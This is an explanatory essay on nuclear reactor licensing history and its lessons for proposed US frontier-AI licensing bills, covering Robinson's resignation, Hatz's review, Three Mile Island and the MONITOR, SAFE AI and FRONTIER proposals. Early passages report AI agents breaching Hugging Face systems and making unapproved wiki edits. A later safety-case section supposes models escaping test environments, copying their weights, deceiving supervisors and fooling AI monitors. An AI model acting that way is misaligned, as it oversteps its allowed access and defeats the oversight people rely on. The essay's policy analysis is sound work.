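# Analogies from nuclear power and past technology regulation, and where they break down for advanced AI

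## What is being compared

Nuclear technology is one of the most common examples people cite when they argue for public control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Others are genetic engineering, medicines and aircraft. All of them can do great harm, and in every case people other than the builders gained a say over what could be built or done. The comparison made headlines in October 2026, when David Robinson left the safety team of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*.

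Robinson had led the team's work on transparency, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, looking for problems in its systems and improving the guardrails in response. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, in passages that TechCrunch quoted and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relayed. He could point to recent cases. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI kept discovering more unauthorised activity.

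Robinson wanted AI firms to work "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with redundant protections and slow, careful planning. Safety engineers call this principle defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) highlights his line, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never come across a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down.

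OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it is expanding its work with outside evaluators. The reply had some basis, since Constantin reports that the company shelved a launch that same week after the model failed safety tests. One layer of protection therefore worked, but OpenAI itself ran the tests and chose to act on the result.

Robinson wrote about how firms should run themselves, and according to TechCrunch he wanted the debate to go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture inside the companies. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, put regulation in the headline. The two partly overlap, since Robinson also thought that incentives from outside the company were a big part of the answer. But careful operation is different from legal control, because a firm could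 copy every habit of a well-run reactor crew without anyone outside having the power to shut it down.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that build them. In the United States the leading builders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several Chinese companies compete with them. Some scholars use a narrower definition that covers only models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. This definition is harder to write into law. Anyone can rank models by their test scores, but deciding which are dangerous requires knowing what they can do, and experts often disagree about that.

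A frontier model is a file containing an enormous number of numerical values, called weights. The weights start out more or less random. Training then adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and further training rewards the answers and actions that people or automated checks judge to be good. Few organisations can afford the compute this takes, meaning specialised chips and the data centers that house them. But the trained weights are just data, so anyone who obtains a copy and has enough chips can run the model.

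Developers learn what an AI model can do largely by testing it, because they do not write its behaviour line by line as they would with conventional software. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try, so developers cannot fully predict what the model will do in a new setting. Robinson called the industry's measures of how well its systems match human values "coarse". Reactor designers can predict more because they start from physics they understand, although plants have still surprised their operators, sometimes badly.

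The leaders of AI companies sometimes express more alarm than their critics do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of powerful AI, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its social and political systems may lack the maturity to handle it. The first claim could be read partly as promotion, but the second is an unusual thing for someone selling the technology to say. Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down.

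### The several nuclear analogies

"The nuclear analogy" can refer to any of three histories, which lead to different advice. The first is the development of the bomb, including the physicists who foresaw it, the secrecy and the arms race. The second is international inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2023, OpenAI's own leaders proposed a similar body to oversee AI. The third is the domestic regulation of power plants, which is the model for bills that would require AI developers to obtain a licence and is the closest of the three to what Robinson described. A person can accept one of these comparisons without accepting the others. For example, the United States licensed its civilian reactors while racing the Soviet Union to build warheads.

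The fullest review of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. It covers 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched two large citation databases, a preprint archive and the web for work in English, then checked reference lists for more. She included only works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations for AI.

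Those rules are sensible for collecting lessons, but they bias the sample. They exclude short pieces that reject the analogy without studying a specific case, such as a treaty or a reactor. Hatz does discuss such critics, several of whom published in magazines such as *Foreign Affairs*, but most of the 43 works come from people who had already decided that nuclear history was worth studying.

She sorts the works by the problem they address. Some look at the years when an atomic bomb was plausible but did not yet exist. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, and Katja Grace, who studied the episode, found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, despite its extraordinary security. Toby Ord concluded from this that AI developers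 should not put off safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI in the hope that secrecy will keep their rivals well behind, because the key ideas would leak and leave them very little time.

Other works concern strategy between rival states. Scholars in this group mostly reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI, unlike a warhead, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, but they still borrow arms-race theory. Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of a patent race. In their model, investment in safety can raise the overall danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence to propose that states could threaten to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure, which would deter any of them from rushing for dominance.

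Hatz's next category is work on international institutions, where a recurring topic is verification, or checking that other countries keep their promises. Her last category is domestic safety regulation. The studies she discusses there all date from 2024 or 2025, and she finds them "quite optimistic". Wasil and colleagues want AI developers, like nuclear operators, to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, instead of waiting for a regulator to prove danger. Ortega proposes that firms decide beforehand which events count as reportable incidents. Trout looks at nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, limits what it must pay and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Others recommend a single oversight body with a clear mandate, or a mix of private auditors and public inspectors.

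### How far the likeness goes

The literature largely agrees on how the two fields differ. AI is software, whereas a bomb or a reactor needs physical material that somebody has to mine, process and store. AI develops faster than institutions usually respond, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. Private companies dominate AI, while states controlled nuclear technology in its early years. Governments also lack a shared view of AI's risk like the one that formed about nuclear weapons after the destruction of Hiroshima in 1945.

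How much each of these differences matters depends on which part of nuclear history AI is compared with. Private ownership distinguishes AI from the Manhattan Project more than from American power reactors, most of which belong to utility companies. The contrast between software and material is also weaker than it first appears, because training depends on chips. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites at length, argue that governments can use chips to regulate AI because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They concede that chips emit no detectable radiation, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no real nuclear counterpart. Publishing weights makes them available to everyone while the company keeps its own copy, whereas a country that exports reactor fuel has less fuel afterwards.

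Speed may be the hardest difference to dismiss. Hatz notes that early papers in her field compared AI with the physics of the 1940s, while recent ones compare it with the treaties and regulators of later decades. She suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can publish.

Her main conclusion is nevertheless that the comparison is useful, because an analogy can help without close similarity. She argues that scholars can take from nuclear history a precise vocabulary for deterrence and stability, even when they are explaining how AI works differently. They can also learn from nuclear policies that would plainly fail for AI. Finally, nuclear history makes bold ideas respectable. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 serious people considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international organisation. The plan failed, but anyone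 who proposes something as drastic for AI can show that governments once discussed such a step.

All of that seems right, but it helps a scholar more than a legislator. Someone drafting a law to license AI models needs the stronger claim that whatever made licensing work for reactors is also present in AI. Vocabulary, warnings and boldness do not establish that claim. Nuclear history cannot settle the matter alone either, because it happened only once and, as Ord and others point out, nobody can rerun the 1940s with a different policy and compare the results.

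One remedy is to compare AI with more technologies, as Michael Vermeer did in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, which considered nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer argues that the right model depends on what AI turns out to be. Nuclear-style control requires a danger of broad harm that governments recognise, and physical assets that they can monitor. The light arrangements that grew up around the internet suit a technology with modest risks. Control is much harder when the product is code that people can copy, as with encryption, while the case of genetic engineering suggests that much can rest on norms that scientists and officials share. This scheme is difficult to apply to AI because people disagree about which of these conditions AI meets. Someone who expects AI to be no more dangerous than the internet and someone who expects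 catastrophe can both accept it and still favour opposite policies.

### The doubt, and the questions it raises

Sceptics doubt that any of the older models will transfer. They argue that societies gained control of dangerous technologies because the state owned them, accidents happened in plain view, or the work took place at a fixed site where inspectors could visit and crowds could gather. Frontier AI has few of these features. A small number of companies own it, and their wealth may make them harder to govern than a utility. Data centers are fixed sites, but a model running in one can act on computers anywhere. A reactor operator does not have to search its archives to learn of a meltdown, but AI accidents can be obscure even to the people they affect. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, could say only that it believed OpenAI operated the agents that had made unapproved edits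 to its wikis. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of its own records for unintended actions by its agents.

Whether the sceptics are right depends on what means earlier societies had of controlling technology. Public control is a society's power to set conditions on a technology or refuse it, through law, courts, regulators or votes. It differs from safety because a company may run a safe system that nobody else has any power over, and voters may reject a technology that most engineers consider safe.

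For each older technology, it helps to ask who owned it, because a government that owns a technology can simply give orders, while a private owner has shareholders to answer to and lawyers to contest those orders. It matters as much who held the evidence, because a regulator that depends on a company's own measurements can learn only what the company allows. A third question is what forced a change, such as a disaster, a lawsuit, a scare among the scientists or a shift in what investors would pay for. The last is whether a court, a council, a state or an electorate could stop a project, and at which stages. In the week of Robinson's resignation, AI executives met President Trump and signed a pledge to adopt more safety controls, but the pledge, which TechCrunch called hastily written, was not binding and gave nobody a new power to refuse anything.

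The comparison also depends on how long control took, because harm can happen in the meantime. The first bomb test came seven years after the discovery of fission in 1938, and by Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the best opportunity for international control had passed six years after that. There is less time to control AI. Hatz finished her review in August 2025, and the runaway agents that prompted Robinson to write became known the following summer.

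## Licensing nuclear reactors in the United States

### From monopoly to licence

The US government first controlled nuclear technology by owning almost all of it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime bomb programme to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also gave the AEC ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. Private firms could not own reactors, and Congress treated new knowledge about nuclear materials as secret from the moment it was created.

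The monopoly ended after eight years, when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and own reactors under licence. Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and President Eisenhower and Congress wanted American companies to compete. A licensing rule forbids an activity until a regulator has approved it, and here the applicant had to convince the AEC that its plant would give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress left the agency to define "adequate".

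The AEC now had to make nuclear weapons, promote nuclear power and regulate it. Walker and Wellock, in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010), describe commissioners who worried that strict rules would discourage the utilities they were trying to recruit. Most utilities were in no hurry to build reactors anyway, because coal was cheap and private insurers would not fully cover a serious accident.

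In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the Atomic Energy Commission that a major reactor accident could, on the most pessimistic assumptions, kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. Each operator bought as much insurance as private insurers would sell, which was then $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped total liability at the resulting $560 million, which was 8% of Brookhaven's worst-case estimate for property damage alone.

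Congress wrote the Price-Anderson Act as a ten-year measure to get the nuclear industry started, and in 2024 renewed it for another forty years. The fund for compensating accident victims has grown to about $16 billion. Nearly all of that would come from reactor owners, because an accident at one plant now obliges every owner in the country to contribute. Supporters say the scheme pays victims without years of litigation over fault. Critics call it a hidden subsidy that gives owners less reason to be careful. Both are probably right, though the shared contribution gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants.

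### How outsiders gained a hold

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor called Fermi 1 near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) advisory committee on reactor safeguards, a panel of outside experts, said in a letter that it had too little information to be sure the plant could run there without danger to the public. The AEC withheld the letter and granted the construction permit. When the letter became known, Congress used the Price-Anderson Act to make the agency publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor application, even if nobody objected.

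Labour unions fought the Fermi permit in court and lost. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that the AEC could let construction begin and settle the remaining safety questions before the plant started up. Two justices dissented, partly because they expected the agency to find it hard to refuse permission to operate once the owners had spent their money. Fermi 1 partly melted down in 1966, injuring nobody, after a metal plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The builders had added the plate late in construction as a safety measure.

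Hearings let citizens cross-examine engineers under oath. But the hearing boards were part of the Atomic Energy Commission and considered little except radiation. A resident who feared that a plant's warm waste water would kill fish had nowhere to take the complaint.

A case about a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, changed that in 1971. A new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC had told its boards that they could ignore those effects unless somebody raised them at the hearing. A federal appeals court ruled that this made "a mockery of the Act" and ordered the agency to weigh the effects itself, including for plants already under construction. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal and told industry executives that it was not the agency's job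 to solve their problems. The residents had won without any new nuclear legislation, by getting a court to enforce a law that applied to every federal agency.

The next dispute was over whether emergency cooling systems would work. If a reactor loses its cooling water, the emergency system must pump in more before the fuel overheats. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The AEC issued interim rules without a hearing, and opponents led by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the rules in one licensing case after another. The AEC then combined the disputes into a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972, took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

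The most damaging witnesses worked for the AEC's own laboratories. Under cross-examination they admitted doubting the computer models behind the rules, and Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge National Laboratory named colleagues who shared his reservations. The agency tightened the rules at the end of 1973, though less than its critics wanted. The public might never have learned of these experts' doubts without the hearing.

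Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The following January, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. The oil crisis influenced the timing as much as the safety dispute did, because the White House wanted one office in charge of energy research. Most of the regulatory staff moved to the NRC, but the United States now had a reactor regulator with no duty to promote reactors, twenty years after the first private licences.

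### What a licence requires

Reactor owners traditionally needed two approvals. To get a construction permit, a utility submitted a preliminary safety analysis, which the regulator's staff, the advisory committee and a hearing board all examined. To get an operating licence, it submitted a final analysis of the plant as built. Since 1989, applicants have been able to request both approvals at once if the design is complete enough. The older system let builders start sooner, but it left them exposed to the regulator changing its mind during construction.

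Much of the analysis concerns design-basis accidents. These are specified emergencies, such as a burst pipe or a jammed control rod, that the plant must survive without releasing more than a set amount of radiation. Even if a pipe is unlikely to burst, the applicant must assume that it has, that the plant has lost outside electricity and that one important piece of safety equipment has failed, and then calculate what happens. A separate method, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how likely accidents are by multiplying the chances of the failures that lead to them.

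In Britain the licence holder has to write a safety case, which argues with evidence that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. American rules specify more of the engineering, while British regulators set goals and leave the operator to show how it meets them. In both countries the burden of proof is on the company, so missing evidence counts against it.

Early regulators had far less evidence, so they relied on distance. In 1950 the AEC's advisers used a rule of thumb for the radius of empty land around a reactor: R = 0.01 × √P, where R is in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so the rule would require about 17 miles of empty land in every direction. No utility could have built such a reactor near its customers under that rule. Engineers instead put reactors inside strong, sealed containment buildings,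 and regulators accepted these in place of most of the distance.

### A broken pipe

Defence in depth is easiest to understand through an example accident. In the most common type of American reactor, water at over 300°C and about 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat away from the fuel through pipes roughly 70 centimetres wide. If one of these pipes snaps, most of the water flashes into steam and rushes out of the break within about half a minute.

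The nuclear chain reaction depends on the water, so it stops almost at once. But the fuel's radioactive by-products continue to decay, producing enough heat to melt the fuel if it isn't cooled. Right after shutdown this heat is about 6% of full power, or 180 megawatts in a large reactor, and after an hour it is still more than 1%.

Two barriers remain around the radioactive material inside the fuel pellets. Thin metal tubes, called cladding, hold the pellets, and the containment building encloses the reactor. Cooling protects the cladding. As soon as pressure in the reactor drops, gas pressure pushes water into it from tanks, without electricity or an operator. Pumps then take over, and if the grid has failed, diesel generators start within seconds to run them. When the storage tanks run low, the pumps return water that has collected on the floor to the reactor.

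The 1973 rules require the emergency system to keep the cladding below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hot metal reacts with steam, which makes the tubes brittle, adds more heat and releases explosive hydrogen. If some tubes leak anyway, the containment holds the radioactive gas while water sprays condense the steam to lower the pressure. In 1978 engineers in Idaho simulated a large pipe break on a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed well below the limit. The emergency system had worked better than its critics feared, but the AEC had been licensing plants for years before that test.

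This protection depends on the layers failing independently, but sometimes they fail together. In 1992 a valve opened by mistake at the Barsebäck plant in Sweden, and the jet of steam tore insulation off nearby pipes. The debris clogged the strainers that filtered water for the emergency pumps. A leak that made emergency cooling necessary could therefore also block it. In 2011 a single tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at Fukushima in Japan.

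Size alone can also make a layer of protection fail. Early American regulators expected the containment to hold even if the core melted. In the mid-1960s utilities began ordering reactors several times larger than any in operation, and experts realised that so much molten fuel might burn through the containment. Because the containment no longer gave independent protection against a meltdown, safety depended almost entirely on the emergency cooling, which is why people fought over it so hard a few years later. Safeguards designed for last year's AI model may similarly fail on a much more capable one.

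### What licensing cost

Many supporters of nuclear power blame regulation for pricing it out of the American market. Construction costs did rise sharply. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares costs in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity. Those begun a few years later cost about $1,800 to $2,500, and some plants still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979 ended up costing more than $10,000.

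The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulators drove the increase. He reported that a plant needed about 40% more steel and 50% more piping at the end of the 1970s than at the beginning. Worse, regulators kept changing the requirements during construction, so crews tore out and redid finished work while interest on the loans accumulated.

Some of those changes were justified. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling, because cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. The NRC then required better separation and fire protection, which cost money but fixed the flaw.

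Regulation was only one reason that nuclear plants became more expensive and that utilities delayed or cancelled them. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. It attributed the rising cost of containment buildings only partly to safety rules. Interest rates also rose steeply in this period and demand for electricity grew more slowly, so utilities had reasons to delay or cancel plants regardless of what the NRC did.

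The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia used the combined licence, which was supposed to settle safety questions in advance, but they still cost more than $35 billion, over twice the original estimate, and started up about seven years late. South Korea also licensed its reactors, and according to Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, it built them at steadily falling cost by repeating a few designs. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler questioned the Korean figures in a 2017 reply. In 2012, Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts, so the low prices may have come partly from weak checking.

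On this evidence, licensing made reactors substantially more expensive, especially when the rules changed midway, but it does not explain most of the increase. The problem would be different for AI, because a developer can retrain or restrict a model without rebuilding a physical plant. Delay would hurt mainly because a rival might get ahead, and a rule that binds every competitor reduces that risk, at least within one country.

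### Loosening the rules to power AI

Governments are now relaxing nuclear regulation, partly because data centers need so much electricity. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within eighteen months. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. Another order that month promoted reactors for military sites and AI data centers. In Britain, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton proposed 47 changes in November 2025, including a single commission to replace overlapping regulators. It cited the roughly £700 million that the Hinkley Point C plant was spending to protect fish.

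Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf criticize the American changes in a 2025 report, *Fission for Algorithms*, for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. They argue that officials are using a supposed AI arms race to justify lower safety standards and a less independent NRC. They also object to plans to have AI draft licensing documents. They say a safety analysis is valuable largely because engineers discover problems while working through it, and that using AI to produce the documents quickly could skip that work.

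The reformers also have a case. Fossil fuels kill people every year through air pollution, so a rule that stops a reactor can also lead to deaths, and rules that protect fish have little to do with preventing meltdowns. But a fixed deadline is a crude remedy, because it treats a review delayed by bureaucracy the same as one delayed because the applicant cannot answer a question.

### Licensing bills for frontier AI

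While the White House loosens licensing for reactors, members of Congress are proposing something similar for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three proposals called MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. Promoting American business is one of the Commerce Department's main jobs, so it would both promote and regulate the AI industry, as the AEC did with nuclear power.

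Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The proposal comes closest to the 1954 Act because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the original version in July. It required risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat,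 has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

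The sponsors describe the plan in milder terms. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, emphasises safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency, backed by civil penalties. Jacobs, a California Democrat, describes the power to stop a model as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, promises clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work. Described this way, the plan sounds more like a power to shut down a plant in an emergency than a requirement to get permission before opening one. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

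A reactor can't cause a nuclear accident before it is fueled, so a regulator can wait until construction is finished before deciding whether to let it run. An AI model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The timing of checks under SAFE AI therefore suits AI better, because it would require tests before a company used a model even internally, whereas MONITOR would require approval before release.

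Its timetable is worse. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after eighteen months. An AI company would probably have replaced its models by then, whereas a utility could wait that long for a decision and still build the reactor it had applied for.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document, borrows more openly from nuclear regulation. It proposes hazard levels for AI modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels used for germs. Federal agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models.

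The hazard scale is attractive but difficult to copy. The Energy Department can sort facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure in advance, and how far the harm could spread. Nobody can measure an AI model's danger so directly. Training compute is easy to count, but a small model trained with good methods may be more capable than a larger, older one. Regulators would have to assign hazard levels based on test results, which are always incomplete. The framework also contains no explicit power to refuse a release.

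In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposes that no covered model be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards. Senate negotiators from both parties were discussing another bill in September. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

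A company's right to sue protects it from an overzealous regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was too lenient, and outsiders corrected this by challenging its approvals. Citizens could do the same for AI only if Congress gave them a right to a hearing or a way to challenge an approval in court.

Companies are also trying to shape the law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and wrote that it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Congress has been slow to act. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

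### Approval without a licence

The executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A White House task force on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

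It is still hard for outsiders to judge how firm this control is. In August, Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the new process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, but that many of its details were confidential. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asked for changes to Executive Order 14409 so that the public would not have to rely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

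So the government has real influence over releases, but the public cannot see what evidence it demands or what would make it refuse. Similarly, when the AEC approved Fermi 1 in 1956, it withheld its advisers' doubts from the public. Secrecy is easier to justify now, because a detailed account of how a model could help an attacker might be dangerous. A regulator could still publish its standards, its decisions and its reasons in general terms, and outsiders need at least that much to tell whether an approval was based on careful review or political favour.

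### What would go in the application

AI developers already write documents that look a little like parts of a reactor application. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Common features include thresholds at which a capability would become dangerous, protections against theft of the model's weights, and safeguards for the model's use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a procedure for deciding which risks to accept. The obvious weakness is that the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and accepts the risk on everyone else's behalf. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists pre-release safety evidence, independent verification and a power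 to stop among the gaps in regulation.

A regulator could require stronger arguments, and Clymer and colleagues describe several in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could show that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, which gets harder as models improve. It could show that its controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. Or it could argue that the model is trustworthy, which would require evidence about how the model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

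The argument from controls resembles the analysis of a design-basis accident, and this seems the most promising part of the nuclear model to copy. Reactor regulators assume that a pipe has broken and check what happens next, without needing to know why it would break. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a model is trying to leave its test environment, copy its own weights or deceive its supervisors. The developer would then have to show which layer of controls would stop the model, and which would take over if that one failed. This works even when nobody can explain why a model would misbehave, and recent incidents provide realistic cases to start from.

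But a capable AI model, unlike a broken pipe, might look for gaps in the emergency plan. The layers may also share weaknesses. If one AI model monitors another and both learned from similar data, the same trick could fool both, much as one tsunami flooded several generators. The list of accidents will also be incomplete. Reactor engineers missed clogged strainers and closely packed cables, and AI developers can predict even less about their systems. An application that acknowledges this would need wide safety margins and a plan for shutting the model down after a surprise.

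Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has assessed nuclear plants and is now chief AI scientist at AI Now, has made perhaps the most careful case for borrowing these methods. In her 2023 *Time* article, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, she pointed out that AI companies liked to compare their products to nuclear weapons while avoiding anything like the scrutiny nuclear plants face. She argued that if they meant the comparison, they should have to prove their systems safe before deploying them.

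Yet she doubts that anyone can do this for an AI system in general. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argues that a safety assessment has to begin with a defined use and defined operating conditions. Engineers can list the hazards of a reactor because they know what it is for and where it will be built. A general-purpose model might write poems, advise a doctor or control machinery, and no single analysis could cover the hazards of all three. Trail of Bits, the security company where she then worked, also told the US government that a general licensing scheme for AI would cover a lot of ordinary software.

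Her objection is strong against certifying a model as safe for everything, but weaker against a licence that covers only a few catastrophic hazards. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or break out of a company's network, does not depend much on who its customers are. A frontier licence could cover those hazards while medical or aviation regulators judged particular uses. It would also need conditions, just as a reactor licence limits how the owner may run the plant, but regulators could not enforce those conditions once a developer had published the weights.

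## Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

### The accident

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had a valid operating licence and had been in commercial operation for three months when it partly melted down in 1979. The accident began with a stuck valve, whereas regulators and their critics had spent much of the decade arguing about what would happen if one of a reactor's largest pipes burst.

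At 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Without that water, the generators carried less heat away from the reactor, so its temperature and pressure rose. As the designers intended, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. All of this happened within ten seconds.

The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators missed the leak because a light on their control panel had gone out, and they took this to mean the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.

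Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water, but the operators turned them down. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, so the crew judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer. That level was rising because water in the reactor was boiling and the steam was forcing water up into the tank, but the crew concluded that the system held too much water. They had been trained not to let the tank fill up, because without a cushion of steam a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, which made it harder to work out what was wrong.

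Soon after 6 a.m. a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve and had the crew close a backup. By then the top of the core had boiled dry. About half the fuel melted, though nobody knew this until engineers got cameras and probes into the reactor years later. The containment building and the steel vessel around the core held, but some radioactive gas escaped through a neighbouring building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Most later studies found no clear rise in cancer, although some researchers dispute the dose estimates.

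The company's spokesmen at first played down the accident, and one said there was no risk of a meltdown. The NRC then announced that a meltdown was possible. On the third day the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. Many Americans could already picture such an accident because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before it happened.

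Before the accident, about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it, according to polls that the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap compiled. The accident killed nobody, but immediately afterwards the public was evenly split, at about 45% on each side. Support recovered a little over the following months and then fell again.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

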